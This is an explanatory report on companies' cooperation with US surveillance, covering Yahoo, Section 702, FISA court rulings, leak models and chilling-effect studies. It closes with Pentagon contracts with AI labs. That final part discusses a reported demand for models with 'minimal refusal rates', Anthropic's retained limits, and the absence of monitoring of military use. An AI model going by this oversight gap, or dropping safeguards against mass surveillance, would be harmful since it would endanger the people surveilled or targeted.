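Yahoo responded differently to a later order. In October 2016 Reuters reported that the company had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming mail for information US intelligence wanted. According to former employees, chief executive Marissa Mayer and the general counsel decided to obey and went to the email engineers without telling the security team. The security staff found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned and reportedly told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages.

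Yahoo called the article misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". Because the statement was in the present tense, it did not address whether the scanning had existed in 2015. The New York Times reported that a FISA court judge had issued an individual order and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature that the government linked to a foreign terrorist group.

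If so, this was not PRISM, where the company hands over the contents of chosen accounts. Yahoo's software had to examine everyone's mail to find a few messages. The order was compulsory, but Yahoo decided how to carry it out and whom to tell. By bypassing its security team, Yahoo may have created a risk that the order did not require. Google, Microsoft and other large providers said they had done nothing similar.

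### Upstream collection and the FISA court in 2011

Upstream collection under Section 702 continued part of Stellar Wind's collection from cables, now under directives. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was created to review counterterrorism programmes. Its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) explains how upstream collection differs from PRISM. Upstream includes telephone calls, which PRISM does not, and only the NSA receives the unprocessed upstream data. At the time, upstream collection could also capture messages "about" a target, which were sent between other people but contained the target's email address.

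Cables carry data in bundles that can contain many messages, for example when someone opens an inbox. If one of those messages contained a selector, the NSA's equipment collected the whole bundle, including messages that had nothing to do with the target.

The NSA did not tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that it was collecting bundles of messages until 2 May 2011, almost three years after Section 702 became law. The court had approved the collection on the understanding that the NSA acquired individual messages. The NSA kept collecting during the five months of questions and extensions that followed, as the statute allowed. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* of that October, Judge John Bates held that the collection of bundles was partly deficient under both the statute and the Constitution. In a footnote, he counted this as the third time in less than three years that the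 government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major programme. One earlier case concerned bulk telephone records.

Bates wrote that the NSA acquired more than 250 million internet communications a year, 91 percent through PRISM and 9 percent upstream. Other figures from the case roughly agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which collects court records, gives a total of 140.9 million for six months. Emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* puts the upstream part at more than 13.25 million "transactions" for the first half of 2011, or about 9.4 percent of that total. But a transaction may hold many messages, so the percentage may compare different units. The reporter Charlie Savage sued for the underlying files because he suspected that Bates had misunderstood the number, as he explains in *Some newly declass'd FISA Court stuff from the 2011 Bates MCT/702 case*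 (2017). By September of that year, he was advising readers not to cite the figures, in *Don't cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers* (2017).

News reports also disagreed about how many purely domestic messages the NSA had collected. Truthdig's *Judge Calls Out Feds for Repeated ‘Misrepresentation’ in Secret FISA Court* gives 56,000 a year, while Courthouse News gives the same number as the total for three years. The yearly figure is correct. Bates estimated from a sample that each year the NSA acquired up to 46,000 single domestic messages and up to 10,000 bundles containing at least one domestic message.

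In November 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted new rules for handling the bundles. The NSA still had data it had collected upstream under the old rules, and the court noted in 2012 that using or disclosing the results of unlawful surveillance can be a crime. The NSA deleted that data. But it never properly implemented the new rules, according to Savage, and in 2017 it stopped collecting messages that were only "about" a target.

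Snowden's documents showed which companies were involved and how requests moved, but the slides contain nothing about these errors. The court's opinion, which the government declassified in August 2013 after the leaks, showed how far the NSA's practices had departed from what it had told its overseers.

### What the oversight board found

The board concluded in 2014 that the law clearly authorised PRISM and that the programme was valuable. It found no evidence of intentional abuse. It considered the core of the programme constitutional but thought some parts came close to being unconstitutional, including the agencies' collection of an unknown number of Americans' messages and their searches for those messages.

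The board's evidence of Section 702's value came from classified case files. In about 30 terrorism cases, Section 702 had led investigators to a plot or suspect they did not know about, and in about 20 it had helped an existing investigation. The board estimated that well over a hundred arrests resulted. About 40 of the cases it reviewed concerned only foreign countries, and about 15 had some link to the United States. In the best-known example, the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier's email address in 2009 when someone sent it an urgent question about making explosives. The FBI traced the message to Najibullah Zazi in Colorado, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway.

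The Zazi case is evidence for the value of monitoring specific foreign accounts. It is better evidence than Section 702's share of the president's daily briefing, which measures how often analysts use the material, including when they could have learned the same thing without it.

The members disagreed about searching the collected messages for information about Americans. In 2014 the chairman, David Medine, and Patricia Wald, a former judge, wanted the FISA court to approve each American identifier before an agency could search with it. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook thought that went much too far. They proposed instead that a supervisor approve the searches in the FBI's ordinary criminal cases.

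In September 2023, all five members still considered Section 702 valuable and wanted Congress to renew it, but a new majority of three recommended requiring court approval for searches about Americans. The three had seen little to justify the nearly five million such searches that the FBI ran from 2019 to 2022. The two Republican members, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, replied that court approval would make the searches too slow to be useful against urgent threats. Investigators found Zazi by watching a foreigner's account, so his case does not settle this dispute, which concerns only later searches of data already collected.

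### The FBI's searches for Americans

The evidence of misuse comes mainly from FISA court opinions that the government later released. According to one released in May 2023, the FBI had run more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. It had searched for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of those search terms had enough of a link to foreign influence to justify a search.

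The FBI then changed its systems so that employees had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and Congress wrote this and other limits into the 2024 renewal law. The law required a written reason and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for each search about an American, and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

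The number of search terms fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, calls the 2025 increase slight, although it was 34 percent. The count leaves out repetitions, so an employee who searches for the same address fifty times adds only one. The FBI can search only a small part of the collection, covering about 3 percent of targets in 2025.

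Even the lower figures may be incomplete, since searches that leave no record would be missing from the statistics. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), citing the magazine WIRED, reports that in March 2026 the FISA court objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records.

The public cannot check this, because the government has not released the opinion. The 2024 law set a 180-day deadline for reviewing such opinions for release, and that deadline passed on 13 September. Baratta (2026) reported the delay in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff gave the administration until 6 November to explain the delay, and on 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued for the document.

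### What changed after 2013

Exposure gave the companies a commercial reason to distance themselves from the government. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the FISA court for permission to publish how many orders they received. In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let them publish the numbers in broad ranges after a delay. For the first half of 2013, Yahoo reported demands for the contents of 30,000 to 30,999 accounts, Microsoft 15,000 to 15,999, Google 9,000 to 9,999 and Facebook 5,000 to 5,999. The ranges are too wide to show much about trends, but the totals are tiny compared with the companies' hundreds of millions of users. This supports the companies' claim that they handed over data from chosen accounts rather than everything on their servers.

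The government's estimate of the number of targets has since grown from 89,138 for 2013, the first year with a published figure, to 349,823 for 2025. The 2025 estimate was 20 percent higher than the previous year's. The estimate may count one person several times, because each selector is a separate target until an agency links it to others. It also excludes everyone who wrote to a target.

Encryption spread faster after another leak. In October 2013 the Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were tapping the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's, outside the United States. The NSA was taking data without the companies' knowledge while also compelling them to supply it through PRISM. Google's engineers were furious and finished encrypting the links, and Yahoo soon did the same.

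This encryption protects against a tap on the cable but not against a directive, because the company can still decrypt the data. Only end-to-end encryption, where only the users hold the keys, prevents the company from reading the contents. WhatsApp finished adding it to its messages in 2016. The company can still hand over records such as account details and connection times, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes.

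Congress also extended the law to more companies. The FISA court had ruled in 2022 that one firm did not count as a communications provider, and the review court agreed in 2023. The opinions conceal the firm's identity, but The New York Times reported that it was a data centre. In the 2024 law Congress therefore added any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

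Critics pointed out that the wording could still cover an office landlord or a repair company, which may have no lawyers familiar with such orders. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to the kind of firm in the court case. Like Forrestal's assurance to the telegraph companies, the promise does not bind later administrations. One bill in the current Congress would narrow the definition and require a warrant for searches for information about Americans, according to the Congressional Research Service.

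In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democrats, leaving Williams as its only member and the board without the quorum it needs to open new investigations or issue full reports. Two of the three sued. Walton, the judge who had ruled against Yahoo in 2008, held in May that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order. In September the board still published a review of privacy safeguards for signals intelligence, finding that the agencies had updated their policies as required. But with one member, it cannot produce disagreements like those that made its 2014 and 2023 reports useful.

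### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it to 12 June, then let it expire. Sledge reports that Democratic support for renewal had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027 under the FISA court's latest approval.

Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 4 December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but in mid-November negotiators had not decided whether to include it. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan because it would avoid a separate debate and vote. Supporters are in a hurry, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak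 Through Warrantless Spying*, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and Representative Jim Himes expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702".

If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally again need a separate court order for each target when it collects with companies' help inside the United States. It had about 606 targets under such orders in 2025, so it could not simply move 349,823 people to the older procedure. Many of them would not qualify, because a foreigner can have useful information without being an agent of a foreign power.

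On 6 June the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would rely on the president's own authority, as Stellar Wind did, and could not by itself give companies the protection from lawsuits that Section 702 provided.

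## What statistical studies show about secrecy, profit and public behaviour

The arrangements that came to light had stayed secret for between about a year and half a century. The table measures each period of secrecy from the start of the arrangement until the public learned the main facts. Only a few agencies counted how many people knew about an arrangement, so most of the figures in that column are rough.

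| Case | Secret for | Who knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945–1975, 30 years | Two or three people per company in 1946 | CIA file, then Senate inquiry |
| U-2 | 1954–1960, 5½ years | About 350 in the 1955 staffing plan | Soviets shot one down |
| CORONA | 1958–1995, 37 years | Unknown | Government released the pictures |
| *Glomar Explorer* | About 1970–1975, 5 years | Unknown | Burglary, then the press |
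| Crypto AG under CIA ownership | 1970–2020, 50 years | A few people in the company at a time | Leaked CIA history |
| AT&T's FAIRVIEW | 1985–2015, 30 years | Unknown | Snowden's documents |
| TEA1 radio cipher | 1995–2023, 28 years | Unknown | Researchers reconstructed it |
| Stellar Wind | 2001–2005, 4 years | 3,033 cleared by January 2007 | Officials talked to reporters |
| Dual EC | 2006–2013, 7 years | Unknown | Snowden's documents |
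| PRISM | 2007–2013, 6 years | Unknown; NSA had about 30,000 staff | Snowden's documents |
| Yahoo's mail search | 2015–2016, 1 year | Two executives and some engineers | Former employees |

The recent secrets look shorter-lived partly because one that began in 2007, for example, can appear in the table only if it came out within 19 years. Four of the eleven secrets came out through a missile, a burglary, outside researchers and a president's order, respectively, rather than because someone who knew the secret gave it away.

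### Grimes's model of how secrets leak

People often dismiss a supposed conspiracy by saying that someone would have talked. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to turn this into a calculation. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, mainly wanted to know whether scientists could have faked the moon landings or climate change, but his formula applies to any secret that a fixed number of people keep:

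L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year. The chance that all N people stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts that rate into L.

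Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, since it can't be observed directly. He assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of having come out by the time it did. For PRISM he used 30,000 people and six years, which gives p = 0.00000409, or about four in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave nearly the same figure. The third case, the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests, gave a value 60 times higher, based on 500 people and six years. He used the lowest of the three values to be generous to the conspirators.

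Suppose 36,000 people share a secret, and each has a 0.00000409 chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one talks in a given year is 1 − (0.99999591)^36,000, or about 0.137. Over six years that makes 0.82 expected exposures, so the chance that the secret gets out is 1 − exp(−0.82), or about 56 percent. If only 100 people know, the yearly chance is about 0.0004, and the chance over 50 years is only about 2 percent.

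Readers attacked both the equations and the input values on the journal's website within days, as PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) records. That March the journal published Grimes's *Correction* (2016). The original paper had used the formula for groups whose size changes, and had concluded that the chance of exposure eventually falls as conspirators die. But the chance that a secret has come out by a certain date cannot fall later. The corrected version adds up the yearly rates as the group shrinks:

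L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

When N stays constant, this reduces to the first formula, so both examples stand. The correction did not change p.

The model's yearly rate of exposure can also never exceed 1, however many people know, so even a secret shared by millions has a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. This limit makes little difference for smaller groups. For 36,000 people keeping a secret for six years, multiplying together each person's probability of staying silent gives a 59 percent chance of exposure, compared with the model's 56 percent.

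### Testing the model against the cases

PRISM cannot confirm the model, because Grimes chose p, the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret, to give PRISM a 50 percent chance of exposure. Stellar Wind is a fairer test. If 3,033 people knew from the start, the formula gives about a 5 percent chance of exposure by December 2005, when *The New York Times* exposed the program. One unlikely exposure does not disprove the model, but p would have to be about 15 times higher to give a 50 percent chance of exposure by that date.

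The result depends heavily on p. With the value from the FBI laboratory, the chance that a secret shared by 100 people gets out within 50 years rises from 2 percent to about 70 percent. Counting all NSA staff as knowing about PRISM lowers p. If only 3,000 people had known, the same calculation would have given a value ten times higher.

Studying only exposed scandals creates a bias in the opposite direction, so the true p could be lower, as Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Grimes acknowledged this problem but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. That may be right for the moon landings, where he assumed 411,000 conspirators, but it is much less convincing for an arrangement between a few executives and an agency, which is the kind most likely to be missing from the record.

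The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, but one disclosure can prompt another. The *Times* article on Stellar Wind, for example, persuaded Mark Klein to come forward with AT&T's wiring documents. Agencies also choose whom to tell. The CIA and the BND let very few people at Crypto AG know who owned it, and recruited the mathematician Widman partly so that the engineers would stop asking questions. The risk of a leak may therefore be lower than the model suggests when insiders are carefully chosen, even if there are a hundred of them, and higher when even one employee is resentful.

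Grimes also assumes that any leak ends the secret. Hagen answers that Klein and the former NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney all disclosed parts of the agency's surveillance before Snowden did, but lacked his proof. Hagen goes too far when he writes that nothing much came of Klein's disclosures, since they supported a lawsuit that Congress passed a law to stop. But the Crypto AG case supports his point about proof. In 1977 Peter Frutiger told the Swiss police who owned the company, and the public got proof only in 2020. Under Grimes's assumption the secret lasted seven years, but the company's customers could reasonably say it lasted fifty.

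The part of Grimes's model that holds up is mostly its advice on keeping secrets. He concludes that secrets last because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet. He estimates that to keep the risk of exposure below 5 percent, a group can have at most 1,257 members over ten years and 251 over fifty, though the exact numbers are not very reliable. CORONA also shows that a large programme can keep important secrets for decades when those involved have security clearances and a cover story explains what outsiders see.

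### Share prices after secret coup decisions

A secret can leak without reaching the public, because a person who learns it may prefer to trade on it. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) looked for such leaks in share prices. They studied multinational companies whose property foreign governments had nationalised, and which could hope to recover it if the United States helped to overthrow those governments. Their cases include the coups in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, and the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. They learned from declassified documents when officials had secretly authorised the operations.

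Their method, called an event study, compares a share's actual return with the return that its usual relation to the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The constants a and b come from the share's past price movements. If a share normally moves in step with the market and rises 3 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is 2 percent. Adding up these daily differences after an authorisation shows whether investors began to value the company more highly.

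After the average coup authorisation, the share price of a company that had lost everything it owned to nationalisation made an abnormal gain of 9 percent over four days and more than 13 percent over sixteen. A company that had lost half its property would have gained about half as much. The authorisations accounted for more of the total rise in prices than the coups did, so investors had priced in much of the benefit before anything happened in public. The Cuban authorisations had no such effect, which the study attributes to wide press coverage of that operation and its planners' poor execution.

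The obvious explanation is that officials, or people they had told, passed the information to investors. Prices alone cannot show who traded or whether anyone broke a law. They also cannot fully rule out a common cause, such as a worsening crisis that led officials to approve a coup and investors to expect one. For that to explain the pattern, though, public news would have had to arrive repeatedly within days of secret meetings. The sample also includes only a few countries, so one unusual case could noticeably change the average.

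If this finding is right, investors learned secrets within days that were kept from voters for years. Grimes's model does not cover such leaks, because it counts only those that end a secret. The finding also suggests why a company might value a close relationship with an agency beyond the price of the contract. But the study covered firms that stood to gain from coups, not firms that supplied intelligence agencies, so it does not show that telegraph companies, cipher makers or internet firms profited in this way.

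### What people read and searched for after June 2013

In law, a "chilling effect" occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the government's attention. American courts have been sceptical of such claims. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court held that a subjective chill from Army surveillance was not enough to sue, and in 2013 it dismissed a challenge to Section 702 as too speculative. The publicity about PRISM that June gave researchers a chance to measure people's behaviour instead of relying only on the fears they reported.

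Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends data on the relative popularity of 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters scored each term for sensitivity. Searches for terms that might get a user into trouble with the American government fell by about 5 percent. Tucker explained in a comment published by Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that she saw many reasons to expect no effect, including that people outside a small circle might not care. Some news reports claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change, which it said appeared only in the United States.

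Wikipedia offered actual counts of page views. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, took terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles in the English edition. Readers opened them about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one straight line to the monthly totals before the leaks and another to those afterwards:

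views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since the leaks + error

The variable "after" is 0 before the leaks and 1 from then on, so b₂ measures the immediate rise or fall and b₃ measures the change in the monthly trend.

The fitted line immediately fell by 995,085 views, more than 30 percent of the total for May 2013. But wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Excluding that article, the fall was 693,617 views, or about 24 percent. The trend also reversed, from a rise of 41,421 views a month to a fall of 26,092.

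Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by about 15 percent at the same time, so these figures can't be attributed entirely to fear. Subtracting the general decline leaves roughly 10 percentage points. Penney also compared the 30 articles that raised the most privacy concerns with groups of articles on less sensitive subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26 percent, and views of articles on infrastructure fell by only 2 percent. Articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19 percent in one version of the analysis, but this was not statistically significant. When he adjusted for the similarity between neighbouring months, that fall shrank to 7 percent, while the sensitive articles still fell by 25 percent. The sensitive articles therefore fell by about 7 to 18 percentage points more than the security agency articles, depending on the version of the analysis.

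A survey of 415 people only weakly supports the idea that the topics were sensitive. Respondents were asked how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint of 3.

Penney's data source also left out views on phones, about a third of the total, according to The ed17 and Tony1 (2014) in *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third*. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised the study's careful method but noted that readers were moving from desktop computers to phones during those years. This gradual shift could explain part of the later decline, though not easily the sudden drop in one month, especially since Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices, which made the contrast between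 the later trends look sharper.

The dispute continued in court, where Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, had sued the NSA over upstream collection. Penney presented his findings as Wikimedia's expert in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018). The government's expert, Salzberg, objected in *Salzberg Declaration* that the comparison articles were unsuitable, that data ending in 2014 could not show a lasting effect, and that the analysis could not separate the effect of upstream collection from that of everything else in the news. Penney called Salzberg's analysis flawed in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019). Two weeks later, Salzberg replied in *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019) that the 48 individual articles did not show a rise followed by an immediate and sustained drop, and that adding them together hid this. According to the ACLU, which represented Wikimedia,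 the case ended in February 2023 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

Salzberg's point about upstream collection mattered in the lawsuit but is less damaging to the broader finding, because readers could be deterred without knowing which programme might record them. His point about individual articles is more serious, since one or two popular pages can dominate a total, as the Hamas article did. Together, the two studies make it likely that some people avoided sensitive subjects after June 2013. An effect of roughly 5 to 10 percent is easier to defend than the 30 percent Penney's analysis first produced. Neither study followed individual users, so some may have found the same information through another website or a more private search engine.

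### Forecast and actual losses for cloud companies

American companies could also lose foreign customers. In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation forecast that US cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. He assumed that they would eventually lose 10 percent of the foreign market to European and Asian competitors for the lower figure, and 20 percent for the higher. He relied partly on an industry survey in which 10 percent of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought this forecast too low and put the possible loss at $180 billion by 2016, because American customers might leave too and other countries' providers would also suffer.

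Some customers did leave. In 2014 the German government decided not to renew a Verizon contract for network services. Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in December 2013, and Brazilian officials told reporters that anger about the NSA had hurt the American bid. Boeing had no part in PRISM, so a company can lose business because other firms cooperated.

The large losses predicted for the cloud market did not occur. Amazon's cloud revenue grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. European competitors did not take over the market either, although Castro's forecast had assumed they would. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, reported in July 2025 that European providers held about 15 percent of their home market, down from 29 percent in 2017, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 percent.

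American companies might have grown even faster without the leaks, but nobody can observe the sales they would have made. A loss of a few percent of foreign revenue would be very hard to detect in a market growing so quickly. Amazon was also not among the nine companies on the NSA's slide, so its growth is an imperfect test of how exposure affected those that were. But foreign customers who disliked American surveillance had few alternatives of similar size and price, much like the governments that kept buying from Crypto AG after the Bühler affair.

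## What contracts and official statements show about AI labs

The Pentagon announced its first large contracts with AI labs as soon as it awarded them, whereas the arrangements with the telegraph companies and Crypto AG stayed secret for decades. The Pentagon did not publish the contracts' terms, but part of the text came out in 2026 through a lawsuit. Emails and sworn statements also became public in court through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. None of this material shows a lab secretly giving an intelligence agency anything like the access to messages that Crypto AG's equipment provided. But outsiders still know little about how the military uses the models or who checks that use.

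### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office said the labs would help it develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision (CDAO, 2025).

The $200 million is a ceiling, and actual payments may be far smaller. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payment from the federal government came from a different contract, worth $3.5 million, with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. That contract was never secret, but seeing it requires an account on the government's procurement website, and hardly anyone noticed it.

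The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing its facilities for Top Secret work.

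### 400 pages from a lawsuit

The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has posted the documents on its website. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out, covering the four agreements of July 2025 and later amendments. The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, military intelligence and "warfighting".

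All four contracts contain a clause under which the lab and the military share information with each other. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract also provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help staff use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American operations around the world. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of data at Cambridge, told Biddle that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together.

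The documents show what the two sides agreed the engineers could do, but not where any of the engineers went or what they worked on. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. OpenAI's contract is also the only released one that covers use on classified networks. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

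### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents, a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines requests. Models usually decline requests because their developers trained them to avoid certain kinds of help. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny having agreed to this. OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it.

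The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to check. Both sides signed a paper on 6 February 2026 accepting an expanded P00003, but that does not settle which text they accepted. The request itself is well documented, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. Whether OpenAI ever accepted it will remain uncertain until the government releases a signed copy that includes the disputed passage.

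An agency can have ordinary reasons for wanting a model that refuses less often. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement to suit the agency's work. But when a model rarely refuses, the only remaining limits are the contract's prohibitions and officials' own restraint in what they ask for.

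### Two limits that Anthropic kept

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for the public. The Pentagon rules allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system attacks people without a human making the decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or stop the model from answering them. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring could not interrupt the model.

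In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered similar wording added to all the department's contracts for AI services.

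Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the limits on weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He said Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a use could be lawful and still go too far. Better models would weaken the objection about weapons but strengthen the one about surveillance.

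The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from an administration-aligned think tank, adds that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations. For example, Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to a limit.

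A commander would have good reason to object to that telephone call. The objection is much weaker against the two prohibitions themselves, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Its main protection was that officials might hesitate to break a signed agreement, and that it could complain if it found out they had.

### The ban and Anthropic's competitors

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", shutting it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have meant declaring the company essential to national security and making its voluntary cooperation compulsory.

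Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

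OpenAI's amendment is dated the same day as the president's order. The company announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and defended it in a blog post the next day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards OpenAI had announced "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. OpenAI responds that its signed contract forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

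At least the first two of these limits closely resemble those the Pentagon had rejected when Anthropic sought them. OpenAI's wording may give officials more discretion, or the Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to its terms. The released pages do not show whether either explanation is correct, partly because the government withheld the oversight section.

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on classified systems: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Two senators knew about the programme but had to ask for its rules. Elizabeth Warren complained in a July letter that the Pentagon had given virtually no details of the terms. Mark Warner had already objected in a letter that Hegseth's January AI strategy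 left out governance (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

The military continued to use Claude after the ban. In March The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the military does with its models. A supplier that cannot tell whether its product was used in a particular strike also has no way to tell whether the customer has kept to the contract.

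### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had made designations under two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California heard the challenge to the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under a procurement law for national security systems. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

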